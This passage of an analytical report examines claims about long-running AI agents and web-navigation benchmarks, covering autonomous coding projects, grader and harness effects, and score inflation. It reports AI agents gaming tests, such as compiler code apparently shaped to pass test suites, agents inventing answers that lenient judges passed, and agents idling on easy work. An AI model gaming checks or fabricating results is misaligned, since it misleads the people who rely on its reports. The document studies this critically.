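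The overall rates can be misleading, because an agent that does nothing passes a fifth of the test. GPT-4o with the sleep tool scored 46%. It passed all 20 tasks in which nothing happens, about half of those that require only watching, and 6 of the 42 that require action.

On the tasks that require action, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded more often with sleep (60%) than with "wait for" (50%). The "wait for" tool monitors only the open page, which is probably a handicap when the important message is in a conversation the agent hasn't opened.

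## Developers' reports of runs lasting hours or days

Companies often describe a new model by how long it can work without help. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from September 2025, Anthropic reports that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex, multi-step tasks. This describes running time, so it doesn't conflict with METR's estimate that the same model has a 50% time horizon of two to three hours.

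The announcement names no task, finished product or log of the run. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours*, noted that Anthropic had given no specific details. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports more concretely that the model spent the 30 hours building an entire application with minimal oversight, compared with seven hours for the earlier Opus 4. A customer quoted in the announcement also mentions "30+ hours of autonomous coding". Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*, identifies the customer as Sean Ward, chief executive of iGent AI. Without the application or a log, outsiders can't tell whether the model was as productive in the thirtieth hour as in the first, and a report that it kept its focus for 30 hours doesn't show that it finished the job.

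The claims for the models of autumn 2026 are bigger. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (agents that a lead agent starts and directs). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language that a program can check line by line. In June, Anthropic had reported more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research by Mythos 5.

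| Model | Reported time | Observer | Task | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | Anthropic; one customer | Not named | Not named; an application, according to Fortune |
| Mythos 5 | More than a week | Anthropic | Compare cells across 138 animal species | A model that identifies cell types; Anthropic planned to publish the results later |
| Fable 5.2 | "Days" | Anthropic | Engineering work, not specified | Not named |
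| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 30 hours | Anthropic | Formalize Fermat's Last Theorem | A formal proof |

The formal proof is the strongest of these, because a program can confirm that it is correct whoever wrote it. But the 30 hours are hard to interpret without knowing how many agents worked at once and how much of the necessary mathematics people had already formalized. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports in its headline that Fable 5.2 built an operating system from scratch. How much this shows depends heavily on what the operating system can do. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, notes that the model, which can work for days, also sometimes ends its turn before the work is done.

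### A C compiler by 16 agents

Two projects from early 2026 are much better documented, because their makers released the code. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions for a processor. Wilson Lin, an engineer at the programming-tools company Cursor, had a far larger team write a web browser called FastRender. The figures come from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and an interview with Lin in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*.

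| | C compiler | Web browser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not given |
| Size | 100,000 lines | More than a million lines |
| Test results | 99% on most compiler test suites | Not given |
| Existing software | GCC, an established compiler, for debugging and for parts of the build | Libraries for reading pages, layout and JavaScript |

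The two-week compiler project was split into nearly 2,000 sessions among 16 agents. Even if all the agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. Carlini put each agent in a loop that started a new session, with an empty context window, whenever the last one ended. The agent read the progress notes, claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and released the claim.

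The result can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It can also compile and run the game Doom.

Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks but put a lot of work into the tests and feedback that guided them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every change. A more serious problem came with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and each agent could look for a different bug. The agents might have stayed stuck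 without this idea, so the project as a whole was less autonomous than the individual sessions.

The compiler still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes and the agents' version needed more than 60. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration. Even with every optimization turned on, the compiler produces slower code than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, because repairs often broke something else, so another two weeks would probably not have helped much.

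Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He judged the compiler a competent textbook design, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and found nothing new in it. He also found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general, and concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. The project's public list of bugs appeared to support this. A 99% pass rate therefore overstates how well the compiler would handle an unfamiliar program.

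Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. Lattner thought the model had clearly learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, another established compiler project, and had in effect translated large parts of them into the programming language Rust. He didn't object to this, having learned from GCC himself, but it means the project shows less about how agents would manage a large program with no well-known precedents.

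### A web browser by 2,000 agents

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a web browser built by AI agents "kind of works" after a week without human intervention, in a post that drew more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*). Once the run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Planning agents divided the work into tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

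Two days after Lin's post, a programmer tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the most recent 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly, and suggests that the browser had never been buildable.

That suggestion went further than the evidence. The project has nearly 30,000 commits. If all of them date from the week-long run, they average about 180 an hour, so 100 commits cover little more than half an hour. Lin told Willison that the agents were allowed to leave small errors for others to fix a few commits later, because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them all down. That explains why many commits fail, but the announcement of the browser should still have pointed to a version that works.

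Within days the project had build instructions. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that following them produced a working window. Google's home page and Willison's site were readable and looked mostly right, though a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button. The repairs came after the week that Cursor had advertised, so the version it announced was less usable than the one Willison tried.

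JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work at all. An agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part of the browser.

Truell had described the rendering engine as "from-scratch". nindalf, a commenter on a programmers' forum, pointed out that the browser used existing libraries to read pages and run JavaScript, and dismissed it as Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, "with extra steps". Willison noted that the rendering faults are evidence against this, because an existing engine would not make such obvious mistakes. But the agents also borrowed a library that handles much of the page layout. Lin told Willison that the instructions had not specified which parts the agents should write themselves.

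The amount of code is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Truell claimed more than three million lines, and Lin more than one million. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, said that Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each. He was impressed that the agents could manage so much code, even poorly, but called the product "definitely not a good browser engine".

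The programmer behind embedding-shapes then built a browser with one agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code, displays pages successfully and uses no outside Rust libraries. A person directed the agent throughout, so the project was less autonomous than Cursor's. Still, the result suggests that a basic browser needs much less than a week of work by 2,000 agents, and that a large part of Cursor's computing made up for the lack of a person directing the work.

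Cursor has not said what that computing cost, but a screenshot of a later run gives an idea of the scale. That run used a single machine and worked only on page styling. After 46 hours, the counter showed 12.9 billion tokens in one direction and 514 million in the other, presumably input and output. The whole compiler took 2 billion and 140 million tokens, respectively. At the compiler's prices, those 46 hours would have cost roughly $70,000 to $130,000, though this is only a rough guide because OpenAI's prices are different.

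### Ten days with a person on call

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions of a long run more fully. The Salesforce researchers asked an agent to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning. Training is faster if a model can learn from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself, but its performance collapses if the attempts are too old. The published work offered a correction that prevents the collapse. The agent had to show both the collapse and the effect of the correction, on a small model and a large one.

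A clock woke the lead agent 211 times over eight of the ten days, or about once every 55 minutes. Each time, the agent read its files, applied rules it had written in advance, made decisions, saved its notes and went back to sleep until a time it had chosen. Its context was reset 47 times, and it resumed from the files after each reset. It gave most of the work to other agents, in 438 sessions, and ran about 40 experiments.

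A person checked in once a day. The agent referred 25 questions to people over the ten days, and the record also lists nine decisions that only the person in charge could make. The experiments used 2,215 of the 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time allowed. The agent probably spent much of the ten days waiting for models to train, which would take just as long for a person.

The agent reproduced the finding at both sizes. It also cut one training step of the large model from 958 seconds to 180. A separate reviewing agent, which saw the plans and evidence but not the earlier conversation, made seven critical findings in 30 reviews. One was that a proposed set of tasks could be passed without being solved.

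The last experiment, which compared the full method with a control, is less convincing than the others because its test environment went through four redesigns. One was needed because the first version was too easy to show a difference between the two. Researchers who keep changing a test until a difference appears can end up with the result they expected. The reviews and the rules written in advance reduce this risk but don't remove it. Nijkamp and colleagues describe the project as a single case that proves such a run is possible, not as a benchmark.

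This claim is modest, and the run is documented well enough to show that the agent needed two or three answers a day. A report of "ten days of autonomous research" would have left that out.

### Twenty hours on FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE, a test by the company Proximal, gives agents very long programming and research tasks. When the first version became available on Prime Intellect's platform, that company's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reported that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of the tasks. In one task, which Prime Intellect helped design, agents had to speed up an AI model without changing its output. Only two runs came close to the speed of a version optimized by human engineers. In most of the others, the agent understood the model well enough, but its faster code either changed the results or sped up only part of the work.

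Claude Fable 5 later took first place. Proximal reported that the model worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks and reached the maximum score on some. The maximum scores are more informative than the run lengths. According to AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Proximal Labs FrontierSWE*, tasks had time limits of about 20 hours, so a run of nearly 20 hours mainly shows that the agent kept going until its time was almost up.

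The current version of FrontierSWE, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language or training a weather-forecasting model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, every model uses the same simple harness, has up to 20 hours per task and attempts each task five times. The public leaderboard gives the average score, the best and worst of the five runs, and the average cost and time.

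Anthropic lists scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 62.3% for Opus 5.5, 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Each run is scored from 0 to 100%, so Fable 5.2 did not necessarily complete 70% of the tasks. These scores include the bad runs, unlike a claim that a model can work for days.

### Why running time is weak evidence

Running time is not a reliable measure of an agent's ability, because a slow agent can run for longer than a good one. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor, reports that Fable 5 landed a spacecraft on a simulated moon in a couple of hours. An Opus model had run for more than twelve hours without a result.

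Agents can also stay busy while achieving little. Carlini found that Claude, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, and limited this by having it test a small sample by default. In Lin's first set-up, where all the agents had equal status, they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods. Twenty agents sometimes got through only as much work as two or three. ZenML reports that in SWE-Marathon, another test of long programming tasks, the average attempt used 31 million tokens and the longest 877 million, but the best agent solved only 26% of the tasks.

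Elapsed time also doesn't show how many agents were working. A week of Cursor's browser project, with its peak number of agents running, amounts to about 38 years of agent time. Two weeks of the compiler project amount to 32 weeks of agent time.

Developers also choose which runs to announce. If an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a very large project, a company that tries 20 such projects has an 88% chance of at least one success, and its announcement would look the same as one about an agent that nearly always finishes. In another instalment of Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an engineer describes going to bed and waking to find that Fable 5 had made real progress for eight hours. The engineer had no reason to mention nights when it hadn't, and Anthropic had little reason to publish accounts of them. To estimate reliability, a reader needs the number of attempts and the outcome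 of each.

A single success proves that something is possible. In January 2026, Willison predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and within weeks saw a result of roughly the predicted quality. That one example was enough to show that the date was too late. The compiler and the ten-day reproduction also prove that work can continue through dozens or thousands of memory resets if the agents keep good notes, but neither project shows how often a repeat attempt would succeed.

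Such projects become more informative when someone repeats them with new models. Carlini set the same compiler task for each model in the Claude 4 series, and all of them had time to keep working. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

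## Web navigation: the tests and the scores

Web agents work on sites that other people own and change, whereas the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler worked on machines they controlled, and ordinary tests could show whether their code ran. Published success rates on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, range from 18% to 97% for models released since early 2025.

### How an agent sees and uses a page

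A model can be shown a web page as page code, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and each has drawbacks. Page code is the most complete, but it is long and much of it concerns layout. An accessibility tree is far shorter, and an agent selects a button by giving its number, so it can't miss the button once it has chosen the right one. However, the tree's quality depends on the labels that the site's developers wrote, and it contains little about maps, charts or photographs.

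A screenshot works on any site, but the model has to give the screen position of each click, and it can miss. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, tried to filter a shop's blazers by black but clicked blue, then noticed and corrected the mistake. Agents also see different amounts of a page at once. SeeAct, an academic agent from early 2024, captures one long image of the page, while Operator sees only the part that fits on the screen and has to scroll for the rest.

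Most web agents can click, type, scroll and press keys, and some newer ones also write programs. Müller, whose company Browser Use sells a web agent, reports in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that the agent's biggest improvement came from letting the model write Python code that reads the page's code and extracts data. One short program can replace dozens of scrolls and clicks, but it leaves few screenshots to show how the agent got its answer.

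### Three kinds of web test

WebArena, the sandboxed test by Zhou and colleagues, has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a few others. One task is to plan a short driving route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save the order of visits in a code repository. An agent that posts nonsense or buys the wrong thing on these copies does no harm, so the tasks can include logged-in accounts and purchases. But the copies never change or block the agent, and there are so few of them that developers can tune an agent to each one.

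In 2023, the best agent that WebArena's creators tried, built on GPT-4, completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open-source agent had reached 45.7% by May 2025. That figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do, because the agent used GPT-4o, which is now old, and WebArena's graders reject some correct runs.

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents on live websites, 15 in WebVoyager and 136 in Online-Mind2Web. In one Online-Mind2Web task, the agent must use FlightAware to find United or American flights from London to New York that arrive between 8 and 11 p.m. It has to find the right page, choose the airlines and set a filter for the arrival time. Operator failed to move the time slider to the right place.

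Tasks like this go out of date. Online-Mind2Web builds on Mind2Web, a 2023 test that used saved copies of pages. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% either no longer worked or had a reference solution that no longer matched the site. If an Online-Mind2Web task stops working, they plan to replace it with one of similar difficulty.

Xue and colleagues also excluded sites with strong bot protection, which users' agents will encounter. In September 2026, Browser Use sent several companies' cloud browsers to 100 protected sites, twice each. Its own browser got in on 90.5% of visits, its rivals' browsers on 73.5% to 82%, and ordinary Chrome, running without a visible window, on 3%. The comparison with rivals is unfair because Browser Use picked sites it had entered before. The result for ordinary Chrome is more useful because it suggests that even a very capable agent may fail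 to reach the page if its harness uses the wrong browser.

Live tests rarely include logins or payments. Testers would need accounts on every site, and an agent that completed its task might buy a real flight. The tasks therefore tend to stop at a search result or a full shopping basket, before the steps where a mistake would do the user the most harm.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether agents can find obscure facts. One question asks for a paper from a particular language-processing conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes, but finding the right one without a lucky guess could mean looking up who wrote thousands of papers.

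BrowseComp only requires an agent to search, read and give a short answer. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests grade the answer rather than the browsing, and that agents can often work from text alone. A high BrowseComp score is therefore good evidence that an agent can do research, but weak evidence that it can fill in a booking form on a hotel's website.

### OSWorld-Verified and desktop work

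OSWorld-Verified covers the desktop as well as the browser. Its 369 tasks run on a Linux computer and involve files, spreadsheets, creative software and system settings. The "Verified" version dates from July 2025 and fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. DevStyleR says OpenAI reported 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4. CodingFleet says Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

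The same model can get very different scores on this test. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6%, less than a fifth of OpenAI's own figure. A plausible cause is a harness that the model could not use properly, such as one that required precise clicks in a format it had not learned. Too little reasoning is an unlikely cause, because the lower score is for the model's "xhigh" reasoning setting.

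Results on OSWorld 2.0, the newer test of long computer-use tasks, are just as hard to interpret because of changes to the tasks and the scoring. Tabbit reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 as 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% with partial credit for Astra. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading, while OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. Claude Opus 5 appears in both companies' tables, with 75.4% on Anthropic's version and 70.2% on the official offline one. That 5.2-point difference is about as large as Fable 5.1's 5.3-point lead over Astra, so these scores don't show which model is better.

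### The 2025 re-test: *An Illusion of Progress?*

By early 2025, OpenAI and Browser Use had each reported a success rate close to 90% on WebVoyager, though Hsu and colleagues give 81.1% for Browser Use's agent with GPT-4o. Xue and colleagues, from Ohio State University and Berkeley, doubted that agents were that good and examined the tasks first. A language model had generated many of the tasks from older examples, and many needed hardly any navigation.

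To find out how easy the tasks were, the researchers built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there, without doing anything else on the site. People graded its runs on 100 WebVoyager tasks and found that it had solved 51%.

Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web. Of its 300 tasks, 225 come from earlier tests, some in rewritten form, and 75 are new. They counted the steps a person needed for each task and labelled 83 tasks easy (up to five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (11 or more).

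The researchers ran six agents on all 300 tasks. Each agent started on the relevant website, with instructions not to use Google, because the study was meant to measure navigation. At least two people judged every run from the screenshots and the record of actions, and a third settled disagreements. They also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, and tried it with two models. The scores in each row of this table come from the same runs.

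| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

Browser Use's agent scored nearly 90% on WebVoyager, according to its maker, but 30% on the 300-task test. Operator's score fell from nearly 90% on WebVoyager to 61% on the same 300 tasks. SeeAct, the oldest of the six agents, did as well as three of the newer ones. With 300 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about five points, so the bottom four agents' scores are too close to rank them.

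Task difficulty explains part of the drop. People graded the simple search agent on both tests, and its score fell from 51% on WebVoyager to 22% on a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. It solved nearly half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones. The ban on Google and the human grading probably lowered the other agents' scores further. Xue and colleagues did not rerun those agents on WebVoyager, so we can't tell from their study how much of each vendor's 90% came from easy tasks and how much from lenient grading.

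The agents also had unequal budgets. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps, while Claude 3.7 had 50 steps with its reasoning mode switched off. Operator ran on OpenAI's machines, and its runs often exceeded 100 screenshots and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. In its successful runs, it used 2.6 times as many steps as a person. Some of its lead may come from having more time to explore a site and correct its mistakes.

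Longer tasks were harder for every agent. On average, success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, 49.0% of the medium ones and 32.4% of the hard ones, according to the leaderboard kept by Steel, a company that sells cloud browsers.

Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors. In one task, the agent had to list used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, but it set the filter to 2001 to 2012, so some of the cars on the list would have been too old.

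WebJudge uses a model to list the task's explicit requirements, pick out the screenshots relevant to them, and then decide from those screenshots and the agent's actions whether the run succeeded. It ignores the agent's final answer because agents sometimes made things up. For example, when asked to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use's agent listed some in Wisconsin and California. WebVoyager's judge reads the final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that it often marked runs with invented answers as successful. They suspect this contributed to the high scores on WebVoyager.

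When both used o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and WebVoyager's judge on 78.7%. WebJudge therefore disagreed with people on about 43 of each agent's 300 tasks. Many of these errors cancelled out, so its success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average, though the gap for Claude 3.7 was nine points. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-4o raised Operator's score by 13.5 points on the same runs.

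### Scores in 2026

The best models score close to the maximum on BrowseComp. In September 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%. OpenAI's tables use each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so the scores reflect the most favourable setting rather than a typical one.

Anthropic reported a higher score, 93.3%, for Mythos 5 working as a team of agents, according to Agentpedia. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. If the two scores are otherwise comparable, using a team of agents added about six points, while the three best single models in OpenAI's table are within about one point of each other. With scores this close, a different harness or a few leaked answers can change which company ranks first.

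Agents have more room to improve on business tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Anthropic measured scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026). Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, had scored 31.4%.

### Online-Mind2Web: 42% and 97%

The best score on Princeton University's leaderboard for the *Online Mind2Web* test is 42.3%, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness. In April 2026, Browser Use listed a score of 97% for its commercial product. The table shows these scores and some in between, most of which also appear on Steel's leaderboard.

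| Agent | Score | Reported by | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use | Its own automatic judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | OpenAI | Not published |
| Navigator | 78.7% | Yutori, its maker | People |
| Navigator | 64.7% | Yutori, its maker | WebJudge |
| Operator | 61.3% | Ohio State and Berkeley researchers | People |
| GPT-5 with SeeAct | 42.3% | Princeton | Presumably WebJudge |
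| GPT-5 with Browser Use's open-source harness | 32.0% | Princeton | Presumably WebJudge |

The models differ in age. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Princeton has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard, so the leaderboard's 42% shows what models could do in 2025. A newer model alone can raise scores considerably. On a separate 100-task test by Browser Use, the company's ChatBrowserUse-2 model scored 63.3% with the open-source harness, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 80.0% with the same harness.

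The harness also affects the score. On Princeton's leaderboard, GPT-5 scored ten points higher with SeeAct than with Browser Use's open-source harness. But the better harness depends on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% with SeeAct and 40.0% with Browser Use's. Princeton ran each combination only once, so the smaller difference could be luck.

Browser Use's commercial product has a much more elaborate harness than either. Müller says he gave Claude Code access to the company's testing system and let it revise the agent in sessions of 20 cycles, with several sessions running in parallel. The product also uses browsers designed to avoid bot detection. If some of the 136 sites have added bot protection since 2025, an agent with an ordinary browser would fail on those sites no matter how well it could navigate.

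Improving an agent this way risks overfitting, which means the agent learns the particular test tasks instead of getting better at web navigation. Müller acknowledges that the automatic process tends to overfit, and spends most of the time merging its results on rejecting changes that help with only one task. The process uses only training tasks, and the team then checks the agent on older sets of tasks that the process has never used. This is a sensible precaution, but Müller does not say which of Online-Mind2Web's 300 public tasks, if any, were among the training tasks.

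The choice of grader is the easiest difference to measure. In Yutori's tests, its Navigator agent scored 78.7% when people graded the results and 64.7% when WebJudge graded them. The choice can even reverse a ranking. People scored Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5, 61.0% to 55.0%, while WebJudge scored Claude 4.5 higher, 59.3% to 47.7%.

Browser Use replaced WebJudge with a judge that is itself an agent. Müller argues that a screenshot-based judge will treat data an agent extracted with code as invented, because the data never appeared on the screen. This is a reasonable objection. WebJudge's instructions for this test require an agent to use a site's sorting function when a task asks for something like the cheapest item. An agent that downloaded every price and sorted them with its own program could find the right product and still fail.

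But a more permissive judge can also pass runs that a person would fail, and here the same company built the agent and the judge. Müller reports that the company aligned its judge with human judges but doesn't give a rate of agreement. Zunic, who co-founded Browser Use with Müller, writes that the judge "decides every number you publish" and that a weak one leaves a benchmark open to reward hacking. Browser Use has published its results and judgments, so outside graders could check a sample of the 300 runs.

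Vendors may also leave out tasks. Müller writes that many companies remove tasks they consider impossible, whereas Browser Use kept all 300. If an agent completes 240 of 300 tasks, dropping 30 of the failures raises its score from 80% to 89%. Browser Use calls two of its nine failures impossible, according to GitTeam's copy of the project. The two tasks are to make a meme with a frog in the background and to solve a chess puzzle. People can do both in a browser, so "impossible" seems to mean that the agent lacked the necessary tools.

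Other people's scores can also be hard to establish. Müller's table gives 86% for an agent that combines Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool called Agent Browser Protocol and 81% for an agent from the company TinyFish, while Steel lists them at 90.5% and 90.0%.

The gap between Princeton's best score and Browser Use's is about 55 points. GPT-5's score differed by ten points between harnesses, and Navigator's differed by 14 between graders. Effects like these don't simply add up, but even their sum would be less than half the gap. Better models, a harness tuned for web work and easier access to the sites probably account for much of the rest. Scores from human graders also suggest real progress, from 61.3% for Operator in the 2025 study to 78.7% for Navigator, though Yutori reported the second figure for its own agent. The claim that the best agents in April 2026 were right 97% of the time is much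 less certain, because that figure depends on a judge the vendor designed.

### Long tasks across several sites

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks take a person ten steps or fewer on one site. Two tests published in 2026 have more demanding tasks. For one of them, Hsu and colleagues wrote 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites, and some tasks combine several sites. In one type of task, the agent downloads a file of health statistics, calculates the average number of people who fell ill and posts the result on a forum. People completed about 90% of the tasks. Browser Use's agent with GPT-4o completed 13.2%, and AgentOccam, which reached 45.7% on WebArena, completed 4.8% with the same model.

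These scores show that a good result on an easy test was once a poor guide to performance on harder work. They are not current, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. The test may stay useful longer than most live-web tests because it also includes frozen copies of some of the sites and 400 private tasks.

Jang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested newer models on 200 tasks on the live web. They recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who described tasks from their own browsing histories. The researchers cut the 2,380 descriptions to 696, partly by removing tasks that required a login. GPT-5.4 then combined related tasks into 90 longer ones. The researchers wrote another 30 tasks themselves and chose 80 more from a set that GPT-5.4 had generated.

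One of the hard tasks is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. The agent has to find a real game at each, work out the travel, look up places to stay and eat, and put everything in an online document. Each task has about six requirements, and a language model checks each one separately against the agent's screenshots and actions.

| Model | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met | Average steps |
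| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 42 |

GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of these tasks, although OpenAI had reported a score of 93% on Online-Mind2Web. The two tests use different harnesses and graders, but the longer tasks are very likely the main reason for the gap. All four models are several months old, and the agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

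Jang and colleagues had people check 120 of the Opus runs. Their automatic judge, which grades each requirement separately, agreed with people on 92.6% of tasks. Online-Mind2Web's judge, which gives one verdict on the whole run, agreed on 75.2%. The people also graded each requirement separately, which favoured the first judge. Still, the second judge's agreement was well below the 85.7% that Xue and colleagues measured on shorter tasks, so an automatic judge that works well on short runs may not be reliable on long ones.

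Some of the tasks are long only because they combine unrelated errands. One easy task asks for a recipe for Brussels sprouts, a casserole dish in a particular colour and a video about installing part of a dishwasher. As with the joined tasks in HORIZON, some failures come simply from combining the errands.

Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks in full. If it had met each of six requirements with an independent 68.9% chance, it would have completed only about 11%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Those tasks may be harder, or a single problem, such as a site that blocks the agent, may have made it miss several requirements at once.

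## Harness, budget and repeated attempts: why one model gets several scores

GPT-5 scored ten points higher on Online-Mind2Web with one harness than with another, and other settings can change a score just as much. Several groups have measured these effects by changing one setting while keeping the model the same.

### One model in several harnesses

The Princeton leaderboard behind that GPT-5 comparison is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. It found that earlier work had tested at least four of the models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

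HAL's software keeps the harness separate from the benchmark. A harness only has to provide a short Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The software sets up the environment, logs every call to the model and adds up the cost. It also spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours.

On two of the benchmarks, the team compared a specialised harness with a general one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. It also cost more in most cases, so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending on each task.

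A faulty harness can distort a score in either direction. The harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included some of the test's own tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and threw the results out. Another benchmark required agents to leave the answer blank if they found nothing, but the harness instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore lost points for explaining why they had no answer.

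*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses on longer work. The benchmark has 138 tasks in 32 projects, such as building a board game and then adding undo, replay and saved games. A project takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. Li, Shi and colleagues ran six models on ten of the projects with their own harness and with Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent-building kits. Each score is the average percentage of criteria met.

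| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
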